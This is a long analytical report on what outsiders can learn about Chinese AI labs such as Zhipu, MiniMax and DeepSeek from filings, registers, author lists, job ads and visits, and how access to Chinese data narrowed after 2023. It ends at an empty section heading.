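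This is an average for the year, but Zhipu's use of chips probably didn't grow much during 2025. Its research spending was about 1.59 billion yuan in each half. Share awards rose sharply in the second half, so spending on computing may have fallen.

Serving customers required far fewer chips. Zhipu's cost of sales for the first half of 2025 included 36 million yuan in computing fees, enough to rent about 600 chips for those six months at $2 an hour each. Most of its revenue came from models that ran on customers' own machines.

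The chip estimate is much higher if staff costs aren't subtracted from research spending. In a note on the 2025 results, Dolphin Research put Zhipu's "compute investment" at 3.2 billion yuan, which matches the company's entire research spending. Using that figure would raise the middle estimate from 16,000 chips to 26,000.

Even the highest estimate fits the common belief that Chinese startups have much less computing power than the leading American labs. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

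### Two very different companies

MiniMax had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and lost $512 million. As at Zhipu, much of the loss came from revaluing investors' shares. The two companies differ in most other ways.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Mainland China | Cayman Islands |
| Main source of revenue | Models installed on customers' own machines | Consumer apps |
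| Revenue from abroad | At least 9.8% in the first half of 2025 | About 73% in 2025 |
| Control | Founders and allies who vote together, with 33% before the listing | Holders of shares with extra votes |
| Investors include | Meituan, Ant Group and city-backed funds | Alibaba and Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund |

The foreign revenue figures show that not all Chinese labs depend on their home market. An app-store ban in the US or Europe could seriously damage MiniMax but would hardly affect Zhipu. A change in what Chinese companies and public bodies buy could seriously damage Zhipu, with little effect on MiniMax.

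However, the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. Zhipu's 9.8% is its revenue from installing models for customers abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore (18.8 million yuan), as a share of its total revenue (190.9 million yuan). Zhipu did not break down its cloud revenue by country in the same table. Even if all its cloud customers had been foreign, the foreign share would have been 25%, so Zhipu was still mainly a domestic business, as outsiders had believed. Its later claim that it operates in 218 countries and regions is weak evidence of where its revenue comes from, since a few users in each would be enough to make the claim true.

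State investors in Chinese AI labs are also not always Chinese. Funds backed by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu in 2025, but MiniMax's backers include an Abu Dhabi state fund, according to Maples Group (2026), a law firm that advised MiniMax. An analyst who counted every government shareholder as Chinese state influence would therefore misjudge MiniMax.

Control depends on the votes attached to shares as well as the size of a stake. MiniMax's prospectus, *Global Offering*, describes it as a company controlled through weighted voting rights, meaning some shares carry more votes than others. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a registered office in the Cayman Islands and a headquarters in Shanghai. The Cayman address shows which company law applies to the parent, but not where the staff work or which government has the most power over them.

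Zhipu's December notice ruled out selling shares to Americans, citing the US rules on investment in Chinese technology, while MiniMax allowed large American institutions to buy. Such terms are weak evidence of how Washington sees a lab, because they reflect legal advice about a particular share sale. When Zhipu sold more shares in July 2026, it let the same kind of institutions buy, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate*.

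Later filings can add details missing from the prospectus. Companies listed in Hong Kong must disclose large regular dealings with connected parties, such as major shareholders, and cap those dealings each year. In August 2026, MiniMax asked its shareholders to approve new caps (*Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions*, 2026). Alibaba invests in AI labs and also sells cloud computing, so these filings can show how much a lab expects to buy from a shareholder.

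### What the filings leave out

Companies choose many of the categories in their reports. Zhipu used to divide its revenue into cloud services and models installed on customers' machines. In its 2025 results, it added a breakdown by product, explaining that the old one no longer covered its business. The new breakdown shows revenue of 166 million yuan from "enterprise-level agents", up 249% in a year. Zhipu created this category by splitting installed models into three. Readers can tell because it published both breakdowns, and the figures for agents, enterprise models and technical services add up exactly to the figure for installed models.

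The information is also old by the time it comes out. The main accounts in Zhipu's prospectus ended in June 2025. In the first half of that year, cloud services brought in only 15% of revenue and cost slightly more to run than they earned. Subtracting those figures from the full-year results shows that in the second half, before the public could buy shares, cloud services brought in 30% of revenue and had a gross margin of 22%.

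The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026) reported in July that Zhipu was selling new shares at about 14 times its January listing price. The company hoped to raise $4 billion, more than eight times its research spending in 2025. An estimate of Zhipu's chips based on its 2025 accounts could therefore be far too low for late 2026.

Filings are also a poor guide to a lab's unreleased models. The newest language model in the summary of recent developments in Zhipu's draft prospectus was GLM-4.6, from September 2025. Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026, weeks after the listing, so the model was presumably well advanced when investors were reading the draft.

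### Records on unlisted labs

DeepSeek and Moonshot don't publish accounts, so outsiders rely on less detailed records. The most useful are China's company registers, which name a company's shareholders, directors and legal representative, and record when these change. Commercial databases such as Tianyancha and Qichacha make the registers easier to search, though foreigners have lost access to some of these services.

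Outsiders can use a register to trace the stake Tencent acquired in DeepSeek's second funding round. Tencent holds 9.57% of the partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, which amounts to about 1.65% of DeepSeek. Its total stake is larger because it also invested in the first round.

At the leaked price of 10 billion yuan, Tencent's 1.65% stake would value all of DeepSeek at about 605 billion yuan. That valuation is only as reliable as the leak, and the percentage doesn't show how many votes Tencent has.

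The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes lists of the generative AI services that have registered with it. Entries typically name the service, the company behind it and the date, so outsiders can see which legal entity runs a chatbot and when it got permission to serve the Chinese public. The lists don't cover how good the model is or what it cost, and a lab doesn't need to register a model that it uses only for research.

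Procurement notices can reveal computing projects that no company has announced. In one notice on the website of Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, the buyer seeks quotes to maintain a cluster of AI servers for 12 months, with the option of renewing the contract twice. The cluster is meant to supply AI companies in Longgang, but the data centre is in Guizhou, a different province. Adding up computing power by the buyer's address would therefore put it in the wrong place. A request for quotes also shows only what a buyer wants, so a later notice naming the winner and the price is better evidence.

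Zhipu had 86 registered patents in China and 234 applications shortly before its listing. Patents describe technical methods and name their inventors, but they are a slow way to follow a lab. China normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, by which time the lab may have replaced the model it was for. A company can also patent a method it never uses.

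## Tracing staff through author lists and job advertisements

An AI lab's technical papers may name almost everyone who worked on a model, whereas patents name only inventors. DeepSeek's papers credit hundreds of people, from Liang to staff who label data. Outsiders have used these lists to work out where the company's staff studied and worked. Job advertisements add some evidence about who a lab still wants to hire.

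### From names to careers

The best-known study of this kind is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by the Stanford researchers Zegart and Johnston (2025). They collected 223 names from DeepSeek's first five papers and looked up each one in OpenAlex, a free catalogue that groups academic papers into author profiles. They found profiles for 211 people, and 201 of these profiles listed at least one university or employer. Their software then put each person's institutions in date order to show, for example, who had moved from China to the US and who had moved back.

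An update published through the Hoover Institution in June 2026 added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models and used a stricter rule for including people.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

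Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now produce leading AI researchers without American help, and that the US trains others who then leave. The first conclusion is probably right for many of DeepSeek's staff. But the percentages are less certain than they look, partly because they exclude people whose institutions are unknown. The first study excluded 22 people, so the share of all authors with a purely Chinese career could be from 50% to 60%. The update excluded 85, which widens the range to between 41% and 65%.

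OpenAlex takes institutions from published papers and doesn't record degrees. Someone who took a master's degree in California without publishing anything there would appear never to have left China. A profile can also keep showing a former university as the latest affiliation until the person publishes from somewhere else.

### One name, several people

Romanised Chinese names make the matching much harder because different names can share a spelling. Li Yao could be 李瑶, 李尧 or 李耀, among others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists two people called Yao Li, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) has three such pairs among its researchers and engineers. Software that removes duplicate names would count each pair as one person, and a search by name alone could attribute the same career to both people.

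*Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) tested an improved method for deciding which papers belong to the same author. All of its matches were correct when names were in Chinese characters, compared with 95.3% when they were romanised. OpenAlex can be far less accurate, and *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found a single OpenAlex profile, for a "Xiaohong Chen", with 19,030 publications.

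*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) checked 100 authors by hand and found that OpenAlex had matched 96% correctly. However, those authors had all published at two leading AI conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer Chinese scientists took part, so the error rate for DeepSeek's authors is probably higher.

Some of Zegart and Johnston's results look like cases of mistaken identity. They describe Liang as moving repeatedly between China and the US. According to published accounts, he studied in Hangzhou and then ran a hedge fund, so OpenAlex had probably merged his record with a namesake's. At least ten of the 65 American institutions in their table are hospitals, medical centres or drug companies, including Pfizer and Boston Children's Hospital. Some AI researchers work in medicine, but so many medical institutions is surprising for a company that builds language models. One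 of the nine people with the longest American careers is listed only as "B. Zhang", a name too common to identify a particular person.

DeepSeek's later papers provide another check, because they put a star next to the names of people who have left. Zegart and Johnston named three people as examples of researchers who had moved to the US and stayed, but two of them were on the September 2026 list without a star. So were three of the four people they named who appeared never to have studied or worked in China. DeepSeek's staff presumably work in China, so these profiles were either out of date or belonged to someone else.

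A merged profile usually adds foreign institutions to a person's record, which makes American experience look more common than it is. The error would often add only one paper, and so only one year of experience. Of the 49 people with US experience in the first study, 31 had just one year of it. In the extreme case that all 31 were errors, the share with US experience would fall from 24% to 9%, though unpublished degrees would raise the true share. Merged profiles may also have hidden some purely Chinese careers, so Zegart and Johnston's main finding could be an underestimate.

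### Who counts as a researcher

Zegart and Johnston's own table shows that many of these authors, whom they call researchers, had other jobs. Of the 197 people credited on the V3 paper, 30 were listed only as data annotators and 17 only under business and compliance. DeepSeek's first paper named 53 people in such roles without making them authors, and 40 of them became authors on later papers, apparently because the company had become more willing to credit such staff as authors.

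DeepSeek lists its papers' authors alphabetically by first name, so outsiders can't tell how much most of them contributed or whether some were included as a courtesy. However, the R1 paper marks 18 of its 194 authors as core contributors. Annotators and compliance staff seldom write academic papers, so if one of them seems to have a long publication record, it probably belongs to someone else with the same name.

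Author profiles that merge several people's papers inflate h-indexes, which weakens Zegart and Johnston's claim that DeepSeek's staff were "not so green after all". They found that DeepSeek's authors had a median h-index of 7, against 6 for OpenAI's o1 authors. (A person with an h-index of 7 has seven papers with at least seven citations each.) OpenAI's authors had more citations, with a median of 338 against 249. The one-point difference in h-index is too small to show that DeepSeek's team was more experienced.

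The jump in median citations to 681 doesn't show that DeepSeek had hired more distinguished people either. The update acknowledged that the increase partly reflects how often other researchers cited DeepSeek's 2025 papers. Those citations count for everyone credited on the papers, including compliance staff.

Zegart and Johnston also inferred motives from the data, describing time abroad as a "strategic national investment". A list of institutions can't show whether the state sent someone abroad or they went for a better supervisor.

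### What the newer lists add

Author lists are more reliable for following one company's staff over time, because this doesn't require matching names to outside records. Zegart and Johnston identified a "Key Team" of 31 people who had worked on all five of the early papers. By September 2026, 27 of them were still on DeepSeek's list, and none had the star that marks people who have left. Liang had told investors that staff departures were his biggest risk, but so far he seems to have kept most of this group. The losses could still matter, because one of those who left was a core contributor to R1.

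The update says that the Key Team on all seven papers also had 31 members. This is hard to explain, because anyone on all seven must have been on the first five. The group could only stay at 31 if nobody dropped out, and one of the original members isn't on the V4 list. The members' recorded affiliations changed too. In 2025, 14 of the 28 members with known institutions had only Chinese ones, compared with ten of 31 in 2026. People working at DeepSeek are unlikely to have gained foreign affiliations within a year, so OpenAlex had probably revised their profiles, or the update had matched the names differently.

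The lists also give a rough idea of DeepSeek's size. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had about 150 staff, although the V3 paper had just credited 197 people. The V4 paper later credited about 270 researchers and engineers, and the V4.1-Flash paper credited about 465. DeepSeek may have hired quickly after raising money. But V4.1-Flash also handles images, so another team may have contributed, and the company may again have broadened its rules for credit. Two members of the Key Team moved from the research category to business and compliance between these papers, so the categories aren't a stable measure either.

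Moonshot and Zhipu also name researchers on their papers, so the same method would work there. It would miss anyone whose work a lab never publishes.

### What 1,604 job ads revealed

Job ads show what kind of staff a lab wants to hire. Wu and colleagues collected 1,604 of them from six Chinese companies in June 2026. The ads contain evidence that ByteDance still runs models on Nvidia chips. They also offer several clues to the labs' computing plans, but each clue leaves important questions open.

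| What the ad asks for | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Seed: preferably, experience with Huawei's Ascend or Cambricon chips | It is exploring Chinese chips | Whether it trains large models on them |
| DeepSeek: help run a data centre in Inner Mongolia | It has a site there or is planning one | The site's size and owner |
| MiniMax: help build the company's own data centres | It wants to rely less on renting | How much it has built |
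| Moonshot: coordinate public clouds with its own computing centres | It uses both or intends to | How the work is divided |

The ads reflect the labs' sales strategies too. Most of Zhipu's sales and marketing ads were for jobs selling to businesses, while MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted marketing staff. Zhipu was also recruiting people to win customers in the US, despite being on the American trade blacklist. DeepSeek had only one sales job among 47 ads, which fits Liang's account of his priorities.

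A missing ad is weaker evidence because, as Wu and colleagues pointed out, a company may already have a team for the work. Seed and Qwen can also leave sales to their parent companies. Epoch AI had found the same problem with Google DeepMind, whose ads revealed little about sales because Google already had a sales organisation.

An ad also doesn't show whether anyone took the job. It may disappear because the company hired someone or because it dropped the plan, and one ad may be for several posts. Recording ads regularly would help a little by showing how long they stay up and which ones return. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of ads from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the experience figures for Chinese labs come from a single day, 23 June.

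### How much experience the labs want

Wu and colleagues found that Chinese labs asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience in technical jobs, while American labs asked for 5.5. They attributed part of the difference to recruitment on Chinese university campuses, which the government encourages.

The Chinese average of 1.6 years depends heavily on how the researchers treated ads that didn't mention experience. According to one of their notes, they counted these as asking for zero years. Among ads that stated a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years and the American average was still 5.5. By that measure, American labs asked for about 1.6 times as much experience as Chinese labs, not 3.4 times as much.

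Neither Chinese figure is ideal. An ad that doesn't mention experience may still be for a senior job, so counting it as zero years makes the average too low. But leaving out every ad without a number makes the average too high, because it also removes the campus ads, which are for people with no experience.

It is possible to estimate a figure in between. If every ad has equal weight, the two averages imply that about 47% of Chinese ads stated a number, since 1.6 is 47% of 3.4. Campus ads made up nearly 20% of engineering jobs. Counting those as zero and leaving out the other ads that don't mention experience gives:

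3.4 × 47 / (47 + 20) ≈ 2.4 years

This is only a rough estimate, partly because another note describes the method differently. According to that note, Wu and colleagues had already left out non-campus ads with no stated requirement, which would make the 1.6 a better figure than it first appears. Either way, Chinese labs ask for less experience, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

This doesn't contradict Zegart and Johnston's finding that many DeepSeek authors had a publication record. A new PhD graduate may have published several well-cited papers without ever having had a job. Required experience is also the minimum a lab will accept, and the people it hires may have much more.

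### Risks to the people named

DeepSeek published its authors' names but not their career histories. Putting the two together can expose people to suspicion from both the Chinese and US governments. Semafor reported that Beijing was restricting foreign travel for AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek, and a record of American ties could attract more attention from Chinese officials. In the US, where officials accuse DeepSeek of helping China's military, a link to the company could make it harder to get a visa or a job.

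Matching errors spread this risk to people with no connection to DeepSeek. If software confuses an author with a doctor of the same name in Boston, the doctor may appear to work for a Chinese AI lab. Zegart and Johnston named individuals and described their supposed movements between countries, though the totals would have been enough for their argument. Analysts who need to name someone should first check the match against a CV or personal web page.

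Labs also have reasons to publish fewer names, since author lists show competitors whom they might poach. A few people on DeepSeek's September list appear without a full surname. If the company stopped naming authors altogether, outsiders could still find some staff through conference papers and patents, but they would find mainly people who publish and miss most engineers. Labs would probably keep posting job ads for longer, because they can't recruit openly without them. If a lab only shortened its lists, analysts could easily mistake the missing names for departures.

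## Closed databases and harder reporting since 2023

Labs decide whom to name on their papers, but the Chinese authorities have more control over many of the other records outsiders use. Within a few months in 2022 and 2023, foreigners lost access to company data, academic theses and official statistics. Much of that access has since returned, often for a fee, but reporting from China has become harder.

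### The order of the closures

Rules that took effect on 1 September 2022 require China's internet regulator to review large or "important" transfers of data out of the country. Reuters' *Chinese data provider tightens some information access for offshore users* reported that the Shanghai financial data service Wind had blocked users abroad from some data, such as home sales, since that month.

The company databases Qichacha and Tianyancha closed to foreigners in early 2023 or before. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* reported that Qichacha had required a Chinese phone number since April, and that Tianyancha worked only from a mainland Chinese internet address. Wind also stopped showing overseas clients its company registry data, though the rest of its service worked normally, according to Bloomberg News' *China restricts overseas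 access to corporate registry databases* (2023). These restrictions removed the usual ways to find out from abroad who owned a private lab.

On 1 April 2023, CNKI, China's largest academic database, suspended many foreign universities' access to theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics (Council on East Asian Libraries, *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension*, 2023). Most journals stayed available, though some had already disappeared because of copyright problems.

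### Data exports and espionage

CNKI's *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services* (2023) cites the data-export rules of September 2022 as the reason for the suspension. A Wind salesperson gave a customer in Hong Kong much the same explanation.

China's widened anti-espionage law, often cited as a second reason, can't have been the legal basis for CNKI's suspension, which began before lawmakers passed the law in late April 2023. The law and the closures may still have had a common cause. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that studies by CSET and CNAS, partly on the Chinese military's use of AI, had contributed to Beijing's decision to restrict data.

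The law mainly affects how analysts respond to the closures. It covers any documents or data related to national security but does not define the term. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, told The China Project that even using public information could break the law. In spring 2023, the authorities detained five employees of Mintz, an American company that investigates businesses, and questioned staff at the consultancy Bain.

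### How much had disappeared by 2024

The best measurements come from MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China. Chinese policy documents have serial numbers, so a missing number reveals a document that the government issued but didn't publish. *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024) used these gaps to estimate that the State Council, China's cabinet, published 88% of its documents in 2015 and 68% in 2022.

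China began publishing fewer documents on science and technology after 2017. By early 2024, the science ministry still hadn't released its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025. It also stopped publishing the value of grants for major national research projects after 2019. Courts released 63% fewer judgments in 2022 than in 2020, partly for privacy reasons.

Some of the other figures are easy to misread as measures of censorship. Brussee and von Carnap tested 3,863 links to documents published in 2021, and 22% no longer worked by July 2023. Most of these links failed because the website had been redesigned or was inaccessible. In just 2% of cases, the document had disappeared from a site that otherwise worked as before.

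They also tried to open 517 government websites from nine places outside mainland China, and on average 74% loaded. About 10% were down inside China too, and 13% failed because of technical problems, mostly at the few gateways that connect China to the rest of the internet. Only 3% clearly blocked foreign visitors, and half of those sites belonged to Anhui province.

*Chinese official registries* (2026), by someone who sells supplier checks in China, similarly argues that failing to reach a Chinese site from abroad doesn't necessarily mean it blocks foreigners. Seven of eight official sites failed to load in a test from abroad, but a government site included as a control failed too, which weakened the evidence of a block. The national company register also refused automated requests from inside China.

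### What foreigners can reach in 2026

The MERICS study came out just before CNKI reopened most of what it had suspended. The University of California regained access to its CNKI databases from mid-March 2024, according to CDL's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024). Hong Kong University had regained access to theses and conference papers in July 2023, but HKU Libraries' *Partial Suspension of CNKI Services* (2023) still lists patents as suspended. In 2026, Novosibirsk State University warned its readers that Chinese law kept some journal articles out of its trial subscription.

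Qichacha partly reopened too. Shen reported in 2023 that the company had passed the regulator's data-export review and would sell an overseas version to businesses, starting in Singapore and Hong Kong (*Chinese corporate data provider Qichacha to launch overseas platform after Beijing approval*). This supports the data-export explanation for the closures, since a government determined to hide company ownership from all foreigners wouldn't have approved the service. But Qichacha can identify its paying customers, and some researchers may not want a Chinese company to know which firms they look up.

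The table's conditions for company and court records come mainly from Bellingcat's *China-related resources*, a guide for investigators, as of December 2025. Chambers' *International Fraud & Asset Tracing 2025* (2025) is the source for the change to names in court records.

| Source | Access from abroad |
|---|---|
| CNKI theses, conference papers and yearbooks | Restored by April 2024, through subscribing libraries |
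| CNKI patents | Still suspended, according to HKU Libraries |
| Qichacha | Domestic site closed. Paid overseas version |
| Official company register | Requires a Chinese identity card number and phone number |
| Filings of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen | Free, with no registration |
| Court judgments | Requires a phone number from any country and a WeChat or Alipay account. Most names removed since 2022 |

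Foreigners can still find out who owns shares in DeepSeek or Moonshot, but they usually have to pay or rely on someone in China. Many use Chinese news reports about changes in the company register, such as those on DeepSeek's funding rounds. These reports cover famous companies well, but an analyst tracing an obscure chip reseller would probably find none.

### Conditions for foreign correspondents

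The Foreign Correspondents' Club of China, an association of journalists in Beijing, surveyed 89 correspondents in February and March 2026 for its *Media Freedoms Report 2025* (2026). Of these, 94% said that reporting conditions usually or almost always fell short of international standards. Police or other officials had obstructed 64% of them, and 77% had been turned down by sources who weren't permitted to speak to foreign media.

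Journalists who have had trouble may be more likely to answer such a survey, so these percentages could be somewhat high. Even so, 64% of 89 is about 57 people, a lot for such a small press corps. Almost half the respondents said new topics had become sensitive over the past year. The examples were emerging technologies, the economy, demographics and trade tensions, so it isn't clear how many respondents had AI in mind.

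In April 2026, the Foreign Correspondents' Club of China described temporary detentions, revoked visas, and intimidation of journalists and the people they interviewed in its *FCCC Statement on Recent Attacks on Press Freedom in China*. It said the attacks had worsened since February. The club said it named nobody and gave no numbers because many of those affected feared retaliation. Outsiders therefore can't tell how common the detentions were.

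The Wire China reported that in February, China expelled Vivian Wang, one of the *New York Times*'s two remaining correspondents there, after the newspaper invited Taiwan's president to a conference. Two people familiar with the case thought the invitation was a pretext and that officials disliked her reporting. By May, the three biggest American newspapers had a total of two correspondents in China.

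The *Financial Times* had five reporters in China and little difficulty getting visas. Sarah Beran, a former American diplomat in Beijing, said China is more willing to admit outlets that focus on companies because it thinks such coverage helps attract investment. Foreigners will therefore probably hear more about AI labs' products and share sales than about their dealings with officials. Business reporters still face controls. A phone manufacturer invited one to a product demonstration but asked for the reporter's passport so that state security could approve the visit. In November, Chinese officials barred a Bloomberg television journalist from a summit event because she had shouted a question at Trump, according to ABC News' *China bars Bloomberg reporter from trilateral meeting after she shouted question* (2026).

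The US helped to shrink the American press corps in China. In early 2020, China expelled three *Wall Street Journal* reporters over a headline on an opinion article. The Trump administration then cut the number of Chinese citizens allowed to work in the US for five state news organisations from 160 to 100, and China expelled about a dozen more American newspaper reporters. In 2022 the two governments agreed to admit nine journalists each. *The Wire China* reported that no American outlet had received a full resident visa since then.

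### Limits on travel

Chinese AI researchers also can't easily meet outsiders abroad. Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that people doing important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Reuters relayed the story in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) but couldn't immediately verify it.

Earlier reports make it more believable. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* notes that DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports shortly after R1 made the company famous. Around the same time, the authorities were reportedly warning AI entrepreneurs not to visit the US, partly because they feared the entrepreneurs would leak technical information or be detained by American officials. At least one rule has also been published. According to the Australian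 Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, investment regulations in force since July restrict companies from sending technical staff across borders.

The US government has discouraged American travel to China. Talcott (2026), in *State Department warns travelers to China they risk "wrongful detention"*, reported in October that the department considered the risk serious. The warning may make universities and think tanks slower to approve research trips, though it doesn't stop anyone from going.

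### Inside the labs in spring 2026

Even so, outsiders can learn some things about Chinese labs more easily than in 2022. The labs publish model weights and detailed papers, which outsiders can get without relying on a database. Several labs also hosted a group of American and British writers in late April 2026, during a nine-day trip to four Chinese cities organized by the media company SAIL.

The visitors learned things that papers seldom mention. Kevin Xu, who estimates that he met researchers from about 85% of the leading labs, wrote in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) that PhD students do much of the core research. Their internships last a year or two and give them full access to data and chips. Many researchers used Claude to write code.

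Xu also heard how labs divide their compute. Some split it 3:1:1 between research, pre-training and post-training, and others gave about half of the total to research. But the first split leaves nothing for serving customers, which Lin Junyang said in January took most of his team's compute at Qwen. The labs with that split may have been describing only the chips reserved for developing models. Xu didn't attribute his findings to particular labs, so readers can't check this.

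In *Mandate of AI* (2026), Afra Wang quoted a founder who said that buying Huawei chips was "required" but that the company didn't use them. If that is common, Chinese labs depend on domestic chips less than sales figures would indicate. This is only one founder's account, however, and Nathan Lambert, who was on the same trip as Wang, heard researchers praise Huawei's chips for running finished models.

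The visitors agreed that the labs badly wanted more Nvidia chips. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* presents the shortage as the trip's main lesson. Labs that want Washington to relax its export controls have a reason to stress the shortage to American writers, but a shortage also fits other evidence, such as Moonshot turning away new subscribers in July.

The hosts controlled the attendance and location of most meetings. Wang described long, ritualised question-and-answer sessions in conference rooms and found some labs much more guarded than others. Researchers gave careful answers about AGI. Xu wrote that the visitors didn't ask about smuggled chips because they had no interest in being "naughty guests". Lambert heard many mentions of government help but too little detail to say how much it mattered.

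Members of the group published at least half a dozen accounts, but the writers had attended many of the same meetings, and some read each other's drafts. Their agreement that labs fear ByteDance is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Visitors can learn even less at larger events. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* describes a contributor's visit to Moonshot's stand in Shanghai in July, around the time the company announced Kimi K3. The stand was fairly bare, and staff were offering visitors who followed Moonshot on social media a chance to win free use of its models. The South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China’s AI labs reveals about the battle* (2026) describes foreign guests at a Shanghai research institute asking why a wall map of the AI industry put Huawei's chip at an estuary. A staff member repeatedly reminded them that the map was art and not an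 official statement.

### Working around the gaps

Analysts have found several ways around the closures. Some use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in China, or buy copies of restricted material on Taobao. A VPN isn't enough to open the official company register, which also requires an identity card number. Others pay licensed companies to run checks, or ask a Chinese partner to look something up. Saving copies of useful pages is safer and protects against dead links, but it only works for pages an analyst has already found.

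Asking someone in China to gather information shifts the risk to that person. Brussee and von Carnap warned that the amended anti-espionage law seems to target people who find creative ways around restrictions. A Chinese assistant could be detained, while a foreign think tank might lose its access. It isn't reasonable to ask anyone to take that risk for a detail the report doesn't need.

The easiest alternative is to use what the labs provide, including models, papers, job ads and invitations to visit. These sources are good, but they give a lopsided picture. Outsiders can test a Chinese model almost as well as an American one, while government grants, court disputes and the ownership of small suppliers have become harder to trace. Outsiders are also likely to know most about labs that publish their weights and welcome visitors, and less about ByteDance's Seed, which keeps its best models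 closed and probably has the most compute.

In 2023, Tessa Baker of CSET warned that losing access to Chinese data could lead to "exaggerated perceptions" of China's technical progress, based on hearsay and anecdotes. Missing data could also make people underestimate a lab, since an analyst who can no longer see a research grant may assume there wasn't one.

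## From dismissal to alarm and back, 2022 to 2026

Baker feared that outsiders without data would exaggerate China's progress, but in 2023 many were understating it. Opinion turned to alarm in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The alarm faded, then returned in July 2026 with Moonshot's Kimi K3. The models' relative positions probably changed less than opinion did, since Epoch AI thinks the real gap has been fairly stable.

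### Years behind

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the first US chip controls. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts at the time put the American lead at three years or more. If that lead had lasted, China would have matched the original ChatGPT in late 2025 at the earliest, but DeepSeek's R1 was already far better in January 2025.

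Censorship gave people another reason to expect a long lag. In 2023, an expert interviewed in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* correctly predicted that regulators would relax their draft AI rules, but also thought companies would find it very hard to keep politically sensitive content out of their chatbots' answers. In *AI in Chains*, Qi cited another writer's argument that strict regulation was harming Chinese firms.

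The legal scholar Angela Zhang disagreed that October in *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*. She pointed out that the draft would have required models' outputs to be "true and accurate", but the final rules were much weaker and covered only services for the public. She saw no reason to think they would deter companies with so much money and experience of compliance. The China Project's *This is the state of generative AI in China* also described developers as "plowing ahead" with little concern about regulation.

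Zhang's forecast has held up better. The content rules still exist, and CAISI measured Communist Party talking points in Kimi K2 Thinking's answers, but Moonshot still built a strong model. The pessimists were right that the rules were a burden, but they overestimated how much the rules would slow the labs down.

By 2024, specialists were already saying that China was advancing in AI. Wendy Chang of MERICS said that the country had started slowly on language models but had since made much progress. In November, *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) said that Chinese labs were "steadily" creating state-of-the-art models with restricted chips. This claim suited the paper's argument that export controls on hardware were futile. But Kratsios, who supports a tough line on China, too, later told senators that a "comfortable" American lead in 2020 had begun to close significantly by 2024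 (The Star, *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead*, 2025).

Not everyone held this view yet. At Davos in the week of R1's release, Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, estimated that the US was "probably a year-plus ahead in models", according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley's Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025).

### What DeepSeek had already made public

DeepSeek had already published many of the ideas behind R1. It described GRPO, the reinforcement learning technique used to train R1, in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. Its V2 paper that May set out the main design features that V3 later reused. V2 was so cheap that ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies cut their own prices. Waves began its July 2024 interview with Liang by asking about this price war, and ChinaTalk published an English translation that November. DeepSeek released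 a preview of R1 the same month, two months before the full model.

In early 2025, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* said that six months earlier, few people in the West other than "obsessive AI professionals" had heard of DeepSeek.

These signs are easy to pick out in hindsight. Other Chinese labs had also published papers and cut prices, and nothing in the V2 paper showed that DeepSeek would match OpenAI's o1. But by December 2024, anyone who had read the V3 report and tried the preview had good reason to doubt that China was more than a year behind.

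### A forecaster checks his own forecast

One former guest on ChinaTalk's podcast did revise his view before the crash. Commenting under ChinaTalk's translated interview with Liang, he reviewed a forecast he had made on the show in October 2023. He quoted himself as saying that compliance was a big burden and that many Chinese entrepreneurs didn't seem motivated to build globally dominant models.

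He now thought that regulation had become clearer and that the culture had changed. He also said he had underrated how much easier it is to match a known result than to achieve it first. He defended himself a little, writing that he "wasn't precisely wrong" because his original view had been nuanced. But he gave the date, the claim and the reasons, so readers could judge for themselves.

His explanation also needs correcting. He doubted that a Chinese founder in 2023 would have talked about AGI as Liang did, but Liang had named AGI as his goal in his first Waves interview, five months before the guest's forecast. So Chinese culture may have changed less than what English speakers could read about it.

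### The "Sputnik moment" and second thoughts

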